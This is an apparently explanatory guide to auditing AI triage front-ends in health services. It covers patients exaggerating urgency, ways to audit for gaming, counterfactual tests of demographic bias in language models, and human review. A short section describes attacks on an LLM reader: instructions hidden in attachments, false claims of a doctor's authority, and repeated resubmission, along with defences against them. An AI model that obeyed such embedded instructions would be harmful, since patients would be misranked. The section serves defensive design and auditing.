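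**Limits on repeat claims.** Some food banks and universities give each claimant a budget of artificial currency to spend on what matters most to them. A practice could likewise allow each patient three urgent requests a year. That might discourage requests from people with sore throats, but a patient with severe asthma could use up all three by March. As at Open Up, the people who ask most often may also be in the most danger. Dai and colleagues add that the designer of such a currency needs to know in advance how much claimants value what they request, and past claims are a poor guide if people were already exaggerating.

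**Stricter rules.** Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for the contest between those who set a rule and people who change how they appear to satisfy it. Suppose a front-end flags scores of 60 or more, and exaggeration can add up to 15 points. The service could respond by raising the threshold to 75. An honest person with a score of 68 would then no longer be flagged unless they exaggerated too.

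*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this kind of cost the social burden, and defines it as

B = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ]

Here y = 1 means that the person truly qualifies, x is how they actually appear, x′ is any appearance that the rule would accept, and c is the effort needed to get from x to x′. The burden is the least that each qualifying person must do to be accepted, averaged over all of them. Suppose a service requires a temperature reading before it will flag a fever. Of ten urgent people, eight have a thermometer and need one minute, while the other two need 45 minutes to borrow one. The average burden is 9.8 minutes, and the two who must borrow a thermometer bear nearly all of the total. The paper finds a trade-off between the institution's interests and this burden.

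Trying to help those two people can backfire. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) cites work in which subsidising the cost for a disadvantaged group sometimes left that group worse off. The paper itself finds that adding noise to a decision can improve both accuracy and fairness when people are trying to game it. A triage service could hardly justify randomising who gets help, but it could vary its follow-up questions, since someone with real symptoms can answer an unexpected question about them more easily than someone who has rehearsed.

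Keeping the criteria for urgency secret could harm honest people, who need to know what matters. Someone who doesn't realise that sudden weakness in one arm is alarming may not mention it. What happened in Colombia when officials learned the formula is an argument for secrecy, but those officials were insiders, so hiding the formula from the public might not have helped.

The remedy that does least harm to honest people is to reduce the time a flag saves. If the helpline's counsellor could finish 11 conversations an hour instead of 10, a flag would save 24 minutes instead of 58. Letting unflagged people gain priority as they wait, at the rates described earlier, would reduce the saving only to 50 minutes, but it would limit the damage if faking spread. If everyone else faked, an urgent person without a flag would wait about four hours instead of eight. The drawback is that flagged emergencies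 would wait longer.

Offering a decent alternative to people who can wait has a similar effect. Oz and colleagues argue that if patients in the lowest priority class have somewhere else to go at a reasonable price, some will leave when the queue gets too long, which keeps everyone's wait finite. Their example is private treatment, which helps only those who can pay. A bookable appointment later in the week would give people a reason to be honest without charging them. Anunrojwong and colleagues propose wait advice that doesn't depend on people declaring how great their need is, so they have no chance to exaggerate it.

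### Auditing for manipulation

An auditor can rarely prove that a particular person lied, but can often estimate how many people changed their answers because of the triage rule. Each sign of manipulation has innocent explanations, so the auditor needs to make a comparison with people who had nothing to gain by changing their answers.

| Sign | Compare with | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers bunch just past a cut-off | The same question before it affected the queue | People like round numbers |
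| Claims vanish on assessment | Claims that earn no priority | The symptom has passed |
| Answers get worse on resubmission | People who haven't heard a decision yet | The person is more ill, or has remembered something |
| Claims rise after the rules become known | Places where the rules stayed the same | A flu outbreak, or a campaign about warning signs |

Suppose a form asks for a pain score, and a score of 7 or more earns priority. During the silent run, when the answer had no effect, 110 people reported a 6 and 90 reported a 7. In the first month after launch, 60 reported a 6 and 140 reported a 7. About 50 people seem to have moved up by a point, and the change is too large to be due to chance. But the auditor can't tell which 50 of the 140 they are, so nobody should lose priority because of the change. The service could ask a better question, such as whether the pain stops the person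 from walking.

Camacho and Conover also searched for families in the same town and month with almost identical answers. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. When they recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded totals, so whoever cheated had generally altered the answers and not the total. Similar checks on a front-end would flag messages that share long passages and ranks that don't follow from the recorded answers. Two patients may share a passage simply because the same carer or interpreter wrote for both.

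To find claims that vanish, an auditor needs records from a different source. At a clinic in Leipzig, investigators compared transplant lists with patient files. Of 54 patients listed as having kidney failure, only 17 were on dialysis, according to The Irish Times' *Doctors suspended over suspected falsified dialysis records*. Few claims are as easy to verify as dialysis. Chest pain can stop before a doctor arrives, and the symptoms of a minor stroke often do, so a true claim can vanish too. An auditor should therefore check whether claims that earn priority vanish more often than similar claims that don't earn it, and whether the gap has grown since launch.

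Resubmissions are more informative when the auditor knows what the person had been told. Suppose 12% of people offered a routine appointment report a new warning sign within an hour, compared with 3% of people still waiting for a decision. Illness can't explain the gap, because the people offered routine appointments should be less likely to deteriorate. Some of the extra reports will be faked, and others will come from people who saw that the service had misunderstood them, including urgent cases it had missed. Staff should keep both possibilities in mind when they read these messages. An answer that contradicts a fixed fact, such as the date of an operation, deserves more suspicion than one that adds a symptom.

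The clearest evidence of faked urgency comes from changing the rule that gives priority. Being in intensive care had seemed to show how ill liver patients were until it stopped giving them priority. A service can run a similar test by removing one answer from the ranking for a month, if clinicians agree that other questions cover the danger. If reports of that symptom fall by a third while reports of related symptoms stay level, about a third of the earlier reports were probably prompted by the priority they gave.

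Auditors can use staged test users to measure directly what the other methods show only indirectly. The auditor writes pairs of cases, one honest and one that exaggerates a single detail, and has testers submit both. The first rounds should use the auditor's private copy of the system. Later rounds can test how staff respond, provided the manager agrees and the testers withdraw before they take an appointment. The auditor should report both how many exaggerated versions gained priority and how many genuine emergencies the service disbelieved, because a service that reports only the first figure can improve it by doubting everyone.

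### Messages aimed at a language model

A front-end that uses a language model to read messages can be manipulated in ways that wouldn't work on a nurse. A message may contain instructions to the software instead of a description of symptoms. These instructions may be in an attached document or photo, where staff are unlikely to notice them. A message may falsely claim authority, for instance by saying that a doctor has already decided the rank. Someone can also have another chatbot write a textbook description of an emergency, or submit small variations of a message until one succeeds.

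These need different defences. Instructions and false authority have less effect if the model only fills in a form about symptoms and a separate program calculates the urgency. A hostile message might still corrupt an answer on the form, but staff can compare the form with the message. Limiting how many versions one person can submit in an hour slows trial and error, as long as further messages go to staff instead of disappearing.

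A textbook description is the hardest to handle, because honest people also ask chatbots to help them write, especially if they are ill or writing in a second language. Software that claims to detect AI-written text would penalise them. It is better to ask a specific question and see whether the answer fits, which also works for lies written by humans.

Auditors should test each kind of manipulation on the private copy after every model update, and keep any examples that work confidential. If a real message contains instructions to the software, staff should read it promptly and rank it by the symptoms it describes, because someone who copied a trick from the internet may also be having a heart attack.

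### Fear, and the cost of doubting someone

Faking requires intent, which a message doesn't reveal. A man who writes that he is dying because his heart is racing may be having a panic attack and believe what he wrote. Some of the young people who inflated their scores said they did it so that others would understand them properly. They deliberately changed their answers, but to convey distress they felt the questionnaire had missed.

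A patient who has been proven to lie about a symptom may still be ill. A woman who has twice reported a severe headache and had no response may add a stiff neck that she doesn't have. If the headache comes from bleeding around the brain, the lie may save her life. Staff should therefore record what they found ("no neck stiffness at 11.40") rather than that the patient exaggerates, because a judgment of character, like a frequent-visitor label, can count against someone when they are seriously ill.

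Staff can estimate how much to doubt claims of urgency by comparing the delays caused by each kind of mistake. On the helpline, when few people fake, one successful fake shortens the faker's wait by 58 minutes. The average wait across everybody stays the same, so other people together wait 58 minutes longer. Urgent people bear only about 1.3 minutes of that between them, and people who are not urgent bear the rest. But if staff wrongly remove the flag from a genuine emergency, that person waits 58 minutes longer.

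Dividing 58 by 1.3 gives about 44, so taking flags away from a group of suspected fakers reduces harm only if fewer than about one in 44 of them is truly urgent. If 30% of non-urgent people are already faking, the threshold is about one in 33, because each fake then delays urgent people more. The threshold doesn't depend on how much worse a minute's wait is for an urgent person than for anyone else, as long as it is worse. The calculation assumes that harm grows steadily with time. Where an hour's delay could kill, the service should be even more reluctant to take a flag away.

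The calculation leaves out deterrence. If people learn that nobody ever questions a claim, more of them will make false ones, and the table at the start of this section shows what can happen then. But the threat of losing a flag also deters honest people, while shortening the wait for people without a flag discourages faking without accusing anybody. Extra checks by the counsellor aren't the answer either, because at this load each one-minute check adds about an hour and a half in total to other people's waits, more than the 58 minutes of waiting that a fake moves from one person to others. When a claim looks doubtful, the person should keep their place while the software asks one specific question, and the counsellor can settle any remaining doubt at the start of the conversation.

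## Testing for demographic bias

Staff who doubt what patients tell them may doubt one sex, race or language group more than another, and software trained on their decisions can learn the same pattern. An auditor should therefore find out how nurses already rank the urgency of patients from different groups before judging what a front-end adds.

### How nurses' errors differ between groups

Sax and colleagues break down the 5.3 million Kaiser visits by race and sex. Dividing their error counts by the number of visits gives these rates, with no adjustment for age or illness:

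| Patients | Ranked too low | Ranked too high |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 31.0% |
| Asian | 3.1% | 27.8% |
| White | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Men | 3.7% | 29.7% |
| Women | 3.0% | 28.3% |

Nurses both undertriaged and overtriaged Black patients more often than White patients. This suggests that the levels nurses assign predict Black patients' needs less accurately. If nurses had just taken Black patients' symptoms less seriously, there would be more undertriage but less overtriage. To correct the problem, a hospital has to find out what information the nurses are missing. Ranking all Black patients one level higher would reduce undertriage but increase overtriage.

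The scoring rules may explain part of the gap. A patient who used few resources counts as overtriaged, so if doctors order fewer tests for Black patients, some of those patients' correct rankings will look too high. In addition, the undertriage rate is a share of all visits, not of critically ill patients. It will be higher in a group with more critical illness even if nurses miss the same fraction of critically ill patients in every group.

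Sax and colleagues also compared each error with correct triage, adjusting for age, hospital, vital signs and other factors. Before adjustment, undertriage was 45% more likely for Black patients than for White patients, and overtriage was 34% more likely. After adjustment, the figures were 18.5% and 4.6%. These factors therefore explain most of the difference in overtriage, but a good part of the difference in undertriage remains. Black men were 41% more likely to be undertriaged than White women, a gap that would not be visible in separate figures for race and sex. The paper's discussion lists Hispanic patients among those with more errors, but its adjusted figures for them are almost the same as for White patients.

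Adjustment can reveal a gap between groups of children instead of shrinking one. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, studied 74,564 visits for mental or behavioural symptoms at 15 US emergency departments. Nurses ranked the urgency too low for similar shares of Hispanic (8.1%), Black (8.3%) and White (8.5%) children. After adjustment, the odds of this undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children.

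The paper doesn't report which factor changed the result, but adjusting for the hospital could have been enough. Suppose one hospital undertriages 6% of Hispanic and 4% of White children, and a second undertriages 12% and 9%. If 80% of the Hispanic children but only 36% of the White children go to the first hospital, both groups have an overall undertriage rate of 7.2%, although Hispanic children do worse at each hospital. An auditor of a front-end that serves several sites should therefore compare groups within each site as well as overall.

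Even before adjustment, nurses undertriaged more children whose families preferred Spanish (10.4%) than children whose families preferred English (8.3%). Hoffmann and colleagues point out that emergency staff often fail to use professional interpreters. But among Kaiser's adult patients, those whose first language was not English had slightly fewer errors of both kinds after adjustment. A service therefore can't tell from results elsewhere whether its own queue has a gap.

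### Comparing error rates, calibration and waits

The most direct way to test a front-end is to calculate its accuracy separately for each group. But several reasonable definitions of equal treatment conflict with each other.

Suppose a front-end has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% both for callers over 65 and for younger callers. Among 1,000 callers from each group, 200 of the older callers and 100 of the younger ones are urgent.

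| | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Younger | 80 | 90 | 47% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag on a younger caller is much more likely to be wrong. To bring the younger group up to 67% without losing sensitivity, the front-end would have to cut its false alarms there from 90 to 40. It would then wrongly flag 4.4% of non-urgent younger callers and 10% of non-urgent older ones, so the error rates would no longer be equal. With p for the share of a group who are truly urgent and PPV for positive predictive value, the general relation is:

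false alarm rate = sensitivity × p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

If p differs between two groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the front-end raises no false alarms or catches nobody. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a proof by Chouldechova that calibration and equal error rates conflict in the same way. For most real populations, then, no vendor can deliver fairness by every measure.

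The most important comparison for a queue is how long truly urgent people in each group wait. A false alarm in a queue moves the person forward and delays everybody else, whereas in a criminal court it can keep an innocent person in jail. In a queue, the serious harm is to urgent people who aren't flagged, so equal sensitivity matters more than an equal false alarm rate. On the helpline with one counsellor, where flagged people wait 6.4 minutes and unflagged people 64.4, suppose sensitivity is 95% for one group and 85% for another of the same size. Urgent people wait an average of 9.3 minutes in the first group and 15.1 in the second, and three times as many in the second group wait over an hour.

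Equal sensitivity doesn't guarantee equal waits, because a flagged caller may still have to wait for a counsellor who speaks Portuguese. Waits are therefore worth measuring directly. Calibration within each group becomes essential when the front-end sends people home. Differences in positive predictive value matter less, but staff who notice that most flags on younger callers are wrong may stop hurrying to answer those calls. Flagging the same share of each group is a poor target if emergencies are twice as common in one group.

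All these comparisons depend on the reference label. The commercial software that predicted costs well for both Black and White patients still understated how ill Black patients were.

### When a group is small

Emergencies are rare, so dividing them by demographic group leaves few in each. In the October 2022 test of the Crisis Message Detector, patients aged 18 to 21 sent only about 40 of the crisis messages. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in that group ran from 0.87 to 1.00, so the model could be missing anywhere from almost none of their crises to about one in eight. A finding of "no significant difference by age" from such figures is very weak evidence that the model works equally well across ages.

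An auditor would need about 300 crises in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 97.5% to 92.5%. At 40 a month, collecting them from this age group would take more than seven months. Smaller groups would take years, and combinations such as older Black women would take even longer. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level should also expect one of them to show a difference by chance.

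It is better to name a few groups in advance, publish the interval for each, and say which ones are too small to judge. Services with similar systems can pool their cases.

### Changing one detail at a time

Auditors can overcome the shortage of cases with a counterfactual test. They change one detail of a case, such as the patient's sex, and check whether the ranking changes. If the detail has no bearing on urgency, the two versions should rank equally, so the auditors don't need a reference label. The test also compares each case with an altered copy of itself, so it doesn't matter whether men and women tend to arrive with different illnesses.

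The detail must be medically irrelevant, though. Abdominal pain can mean a ruptured ectopic pregnancy in a woman of 28 but not in a man, so software that ranked both the same would be dangerous.

*EQUITRIAGE* applied the test to five language models. Young and Matthews built 9,368 short cases from emergency records at a Boston hospital and gave each patient an invented first name. They then made a copy of each case with the opposite sex and a new name, except for 22 cases, such as prostate complaints. Using four different prompts, they collected 374,275 evaluations.

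The main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two versions got different ESI levels. It ranged from 9.9% to 43.8% with the ordinary prompt, but much of this is probably noise. Another prompt removed the patient's name, age and sex, which should have made the two versions identical, yet some models still gave them different levels.

| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed | Net share of pairs that put the woman lower |
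|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped as often without these details as with them, so its flip rate is no evidence of bias. The direction of the flips is better evidence, because random variation should lower men's urgency rankings as often as women's. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked the woman as less urgent in about 765 pairs and the man in about 356, a difference of 4.4% of all pairs (last column). Young and Matthews ran identical cases twice for only one model, Gemini, and its answers differed in 2 of 499.

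The bias was concentrated in some complaints. For chest pain, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Gemini disadvantaged women from middle age onwards, most of all at 65 and over. In real heart attack care, the gap in deaths between women and men is widest among the young, so an auditor who looks only for known human biases could miss Gemini's age pattern.

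DeepSeek-V3.1 also tied for the best calibration between the sexes. At each urgency level it assigned, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. An audit that checked only calibration would have passed the model with the strongest bias against women.

### Using software to audit nurses

Researchers can use the same test to examine the human decisions that software learns from. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a language model to copy the urgency levels that nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital had assigned. They then had a second model rewrite each record with the patient's sex reversed. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level (95% confidence interval 0.9 to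 1.3). The gap in US records was 2.2 points. The 1.1-point result replaces the group's earlier Bordeaux figure of about 2.1%, which *EQUITRIAGE* quotes.

*EQUITRIAGE* also describes its effects as substantially larger than Bordeaux's, but it compares its ratio of flips with Bordeaux's difference in percentage points. Measured in percentage points, the net effect is less than 2 points in either direction for four of its five models.

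The French effect averages about a hundredth of a level per patient, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues warn that this pattern in the records does not prove how nurses behave at the bedside. The method can also give misleading results. When the researchers changed only the written notes and left the sex field alone, the predictions became more urgent on balance, whether they turned men's notes into women's or the reverse. An auditor who had tested only one direction would have concluded that the model strongly favours the sex the notes were changed to.

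### Other details that change a rank

Details other than race and sex are also worth testing. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added positive and negative versions of 32 descriptions to 220 emergency records. For example, the patient either had comprehensive private insurance or was uninsured and had delayed care because of cost. For about three-quarters of the descriptions, GPT-4o-mini gave significantly different urgency levels to the two versions. Some descriptions moved the level in the same direction whether they were positive or negative, so mentioning the topic may have mattered more than how it was described.

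This is weak evidence about current products, since it covers one small, old model. Some of the descriptions also include medical information. A patient who left hospital within the past two weeks may well be at higher risk, so a change in urgency level is not always a fault.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that a hospital can run on its own computers. They took 352 children's emergency cases, added one line of background at a time, and told the models to ignore such details. They dropped one model from the later tests because it gave a consistent answer to the same case only 4% of the time. Among the others, 5% to 41% of answers changed, depending on the model. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not reliably better.

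The best result came from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, after the researchers trained it further on triage cases. Its answers changed 5.3% of the time, compared with 16.0% before this training. The original version ranked 17.1% of children as more urgent when the added line said the family needed an interpreter, but only 4.8% when it said they spoke English. The further-trained version showed almost no difference between the two.

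A model could score perfectly on this test by ignoring all added information, so Aljohani and colleagues also added facts that should change the urgency level. The trained model moved every child to a more urgent level when the added line described an active seizure, and 93% of children when it described severe difficulty breathing.

Together, these studies suggest a routine for auditing a front-end:

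1. Run every test message at least twice without changing it, to measure random variation.
2. Make each change in both directions, from man to woman and from woman to man.
3. Compare two values of a detail with each other, such as "insured" and "uninsured", because adding any line at all can change the answer.
4. Add a few danger signs and check that the rank rises.
5. Report how many people move down, separately for each common complaint.

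### Labels that move people back

A change in rank matters most when it affects someone who is about to get worse. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested for this in a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026), they used emergency records from two US hospital systems to pair patients who later deteriorated with patients who had looked equally ill on arrival but did not deteriorate. They then asked several language models which patient should go first.

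When the records contained only neutral clinical information, the models picked the patient who would deteriorate at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary, trying 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. If a model switched to the other patient, the detail had lowered the priority of someone in real danger.

Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) attributes the pattern to the same clinical stigmas that affect human staff.

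The 9.4% and 9.5% are the worst results, not averages, and the rates varied a lot between models. The pairs were deliberately close calls, so a small effect could reverse the order of the two patients more easily than it could in an ordinary waiting room. But a nurse most needs help with close calls, because nothing on arrival shows which patient is about to deteriorate.

The switches are also hard to interpret because the researchers always added the detail to the patient who deteriorated. Any detail that lowers a patient's estimated risk will therefore look harmful, even if it is a reasonable guide to risk on average. For example, if frequent visitors do deteriorate less often than other patients, a good model would rank them slightly lower and would sometimes be wrong.

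The wording test partly answers this objection. The researchers expressed similar ideas in neutral and stigmatising language, and the stigmatising version caused more harmful switches every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The comparison isn't perfect, because one neutral phrase described an established patient with multiple chronic conditions, which also gave the model information about illness. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews the decisions of language models.

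A crisis line should be especially wary of such labels, because Open Up's most frequent users were more likely than one-time users to be at high risk.

### Why some studies find racial bias and others don't

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, seems to contradict Jarrett's result. Omar's team tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, with 32 variations of each. According to Aljohani and colleagues, the team found differences by race, housing and income that had no medical justification. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, by Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), also reports biases that depend on the combination of sex and race. The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, however, found no statistically significant effect of race or sex.

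Much of the disagreement probably arises because the researchers asked different questions. Omar and colleagues counted changes in tests, treatment and mental health assessments as well as in triage priority. A model can put two patients in the right order and still recommend a psychiatric assessment for only one of them. Jarrett and colleagues looked for harm to a patient who was known to deteriorate, and for a consistent pattern. The overall result would be "no consistent shift" even if one model favoured Black patients and another favoured White patients, or if a model favoured a group for some complaints but not others. A buyer therefore needs the result for the model it plans to use.

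An earlier version of the Lee study, *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), mentions research in which adding demographic details did not affect a model's performance. Unchanged performance does not rule out bias, because a model can make as many errors as before but about different people.

Some tests have too few cases to detect anything but a large effect. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* added "White" or "Black" to 45 short cases. If race changed 2% of a model's answers, a test of that size would have a 40% chance of finding no change.

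Even a model that ignores the word "Black" can disadvantage Black patients through other details. Suppose staff have labelled 20% of Black patients and 10% of White patients as frequent visitors, and the label causes the software to move 9% of those patients down the queue. The software will then move 1.8% of all Black patients and 0.9% of all White patients down the queue without using race. Zhang found that GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness, and that White patients were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to arrive that way, which could create a similar disparity.

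Counterfactual tests of race can't find this kind of bias because they change race and nothing else. Only comparing real error rates and waits across racial groups will reveal it, so an audit needs both methods.

### How people write

The cases in these language-model tests came mainly from hospital records or handbook examples, which use professional language. A front-end that reads patients' own messages must also handle dialect, second-language writing and understatement, which these audits barely test. Aljohani and colleagues tested the line "requires interpreter at triage", but a model can show no bias in response to that description of how a patient speaks and still misread a message the patient wrote.

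A Spanish speaker writing in English may describe pain "in the mouth of the stomach", a literal translation of the ordinary Spanish phrase for the upper abdomen. Some people feel a heart attack there, but software could mistake the phrase for a complaint about the mouth or for indigestion. Dialect causes similar problems. For example, a British patient who has "come over all funny" may be about to faint.

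Understatement is harder to test because some people mention the alarming fact in a mild tone, like the man with the heavy arm, while others leave it out. Basu argues that systems can be good at spotting someone at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who says she is "just off".

An auditor can test the first form by rewriting messages. The steps are much the same as for sex or race:

1. Choose about 200 old messages, half of them urgent, and list the medical facts in each.
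2. Ask people who actually write in each style to put the same facts in their own words. A language model's imitation of a dialect may be closer to a stereotype than to anything a patient would write.
3. Have a clinician check that each new version contains the same facts, without seeing how the software ranked it.
4. Compare the ranks, and count the urgent messages that lose their flag.

If a writing style causes the software to miss another 5% of urgent messages, a set of 100 will contain about five that go unflagged because of the style. Five is too few to estimate the effect precisely, but reading those messages will usually show what went wrong.

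Rewriting can't help when the fact is missing, so in those cases the auditor should check whether the front-end asks a follow-up question and whether people in every group understand and answer it. If a question about weakness or numbness reveals four-fifths of the hidden emergencies among fluent English speakers but only half among everyone else, the problem may be the translation rather than the ranking.

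### What reduces bias and what it costs

**Removing demographic details.** In *EQUITRIAGE*, removing the patient's name, age and sex nearly eliminated Gemini's flips and barely reduced its agreement with human triage (from 0.60 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect). It also eliminated DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women, but reduced its agreement from 0.54 to 0.45. Age is a medical risk factor, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. Removing only the name and sex left DeepSeek-V3.1 with some bias.

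Removing demographic details before training may work better than hiding them from a finished model. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a new model on US records after removing every sign of the patient's sex. The gap between its average predictions for men and women almost disappeared, and its agreement with nurses rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.63. They did not repeat this with the French records. A service that uses such a model would need a separate rule for conditions where sex matters, such as a possible pregnancy.

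**Telling the model to be fair** is the easiest remedy and the least reliable. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an instruction to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's bias against women without reducing accuracy, but had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.1. The flip rates of Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-4.1-Nano rose to 34% and 38%. Asking the models to reason step by step was worse, because agreement with human triage fell for all five and Gemini put 93% of patients in level I.

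**Further training.** The improvement in Qwen2.5-7B required about 117,000 cases with ESI levels assigned by nurses, and few services have that many. The training also teaches the model to copy nurses, so its ratings can become more consistent without becoming fairer. If nurses underrate the urgency of patients who describe their pain vaguely, the model may learn to do the same and still pass every test that changes only a demographic label.

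Software can check a patient's notes for stigmatising language before the front-end reads them. The best model in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* classified intensive-care notes with 97.2% accuracy, and did about as well on notes from another health system. Deleting the flagged passages would be risky because they may mention facts that affect urgency, such as a past overdose or a psychiatric drug. It is safer to replace a judgment with the facts behind it. For example, "frequent flyer" could become "six visits since June, four for asthma", which is more informative and not insulting.

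**Lowering the threshold for groups whose urgent messages are missed more often.** Suppose one in ten of the helpline's callers writes in a second language, and the front-end flags only 80% of their urgent messages, compared with 90% of everyone else's. The service could lower the threshold for this group until it flags 98% of their urgent messages, along with 40% of their non-urgent ones. Because the group is small, flagged people would then wait only about 12 seconds longer on average, and unflagged people about two minutes longer.

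A lower threshold helps if the software scores a group too low. It is a poor remedy where undertriage and overtriage are both more common, as with Black patients at Kaiser, because it reduces undertriage by increasing overtriage. Triage for such a group needs better information about each patient, which may require a professional interpreter, a form in the patient's own language or one more question.

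## Human review, appeals, disclosure and legal duties

However carefully a service tests its front-end, the ranking will be wrong about some people every day, and staff need to find them while they are still waiting. On the helpline with one counsellor, 216 people write each day. The front-end flags about 39 of them and misses about two who are urgent. These are rough costs for the main safeguards there, if reading a message takes 30 seconds:

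| Safeguard | Mistake it catches | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Read each flagged message before acting | False alarms | 20 min |
| Read each unflagged message soon after it arrives | Urgent people the software missed | 90 min |
| Reread messages that reach a maximum wait | Missed people, and those whom others keep overtaking | Up to 90 min |
| Let people report that they are getting worse | Decline after the first message | 18 min, if one in ten unflagged people does so and each report takes a minute |
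| Take requests by phone | People who can't or won't use the software | 90 min, if one in ten phones and each call takes 4 min |

### Which messages to reread

Checking urgency flags separately adds little on a counselling text line, because flagged people wait only about six minutes and the counsellor will notice a false alarm once the conversation starts. A check is worth the delay when the flag triggers an action that has serious consequences or is hard to undo, such as a call to someone's family.

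Unflagged messages deserve more attention, but a supervisor who spends 90 minutes a day reading them all might reduce waits more by answering people instead. Suppose the supervisor reads each message within ten minutes of its arrival and recognises half of the urgent people whom the software missed. The average wait for missed people then falls from 64 minutes to about 40. If the supervisor spent the 90 minutes answering people, spread over the day, the formulas give missed people an average wait of about 37 minutes, and everyone else would wait less too.

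On a line this busy, rereading everything makes sense only if the reader could not be answering people instead. The service could instead reread only the third of unflagged messages with the highest scores, which takes half an hour a day and should find most of the missed people whose messages contain some sign of danger. It won't find people whose messages the software scored very low, so the service still needs the random sample that an audit uses.

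### Checking on people while they wait

About eight unflagged people are waiting on the helpline at any moment, and the front-end can message all of them every 20 minutes without using staff time. Each message should include a specific question, such as whether the person has new trouble breathing or is safe right now, because "How are you?" is likely to get a polite answer. People should also be able to report a change at any time by pressing a button or texting one word.

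When someone presses the button to report that they are getting worse, the software should send their message to a member of staff rather than move it straight to the top of the queue. If pressing the button were enough to move people up, they would soon learn to press it. When someone stops replying, staff should look at the message before the software closes the case, since silence on a crisis line can mean an overdose.

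Having a clinician reread any message that has waited past a set limit protects people who never press anything. The service should base that limit on how long a missed emergency could safely go unseen, not on current waits. Unflagged people on the helpline wait 64 minutes on average, so a one-hour limit would apply to much of the queue on an ordinary day, and the service would need another counsellor to fix the delay.

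### How staff use the advice

These safeguards depend on staff disagreeing with the software when it is wrong, but in two cases human review did not correct much. The Swedish dispatchers followed low-confidence recommendations about as often as high-confidence ones, and the doctors who reviewed scores from the cost-predicting software barely changed the share of Black patients in the programme.

The opposite danger is alarm fatigue, in which staff stop reacting to alarms because most are false. If three in four flags are wrong, as in the example where 1% of users are urgent, a nurse who ignores a flag will usually be right. ReachOut's moderators showed no obvious alarm fatigue, since they still answered crisis posts faster than before in the months after their training. But they had a short list to work through, and the risk is greater on a hospital ward with dozens of alarms an hour.

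The share of recommendations that staff accept does not show whether they are using the software well. Suppose the software chooses correctly between two patients in 80 of 100 cases, and staff overrule it in ten. If the software was wrong in all ten, the number of correct choices rises to 90. If it was right in all ten, the number falls to 70. Staff accept 90% of the recommendations either way. The service should therefore record the reason for each override and later check whether the decision was correct. It should do the same for a sample of the recommendations that staff accepted.

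The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily (article on human oversight, Mishcon de Reya's online copy). Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility between suppliers and the organisations using the systems as asymmetric. For example, a supplier can add an on-screen warning, but a nurse also needs enough time to disagree with the system, which only the employer can provide.

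### Other ways in, and a way to object

Pulse reports a Health Foundation survey in which 49% of people said they would be willing to use the NHS App's triage feature. Keeping the phone line open helps, but phoning doesn't suit everyone either. The University of Oxford's *Whatever happened to all those attempts to change access to General Practice?* describes a training exercise with imaginary patients based on its case studies. One is a single parent who can't phone at eight because of the school run and may not manage an online form while looking after children. Another is homeless and may have neither a phone nor internet access. A third has a mental health condition and prefers to book online to avoid reception staff.

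Receptionists should ask callers the same questions as the form and put their requests in the same queue. If callers go into a separate list, waiting times on the two lists will diverge, and people will learn which is faster. If a practice gets sixty requests on a Monday, twelve of them by phone or at the desk, those twelve would take a receptionist about 50 minutes at four minutes each.

People also need a way to object to the ranking itself. Someone whom the software has ranked wrongly can't wait a fortnight for a reply to a complaint, so the first stage of an appeal should be a button that gets a person to read the case within minutes. This matters most when the software has advised self-care, because an objection may be the only thing that prompts the service to look at the case again. If five of the sixty patients object and each case takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes fifteen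 minutes. A slower complaints process can then look at what went wrong.

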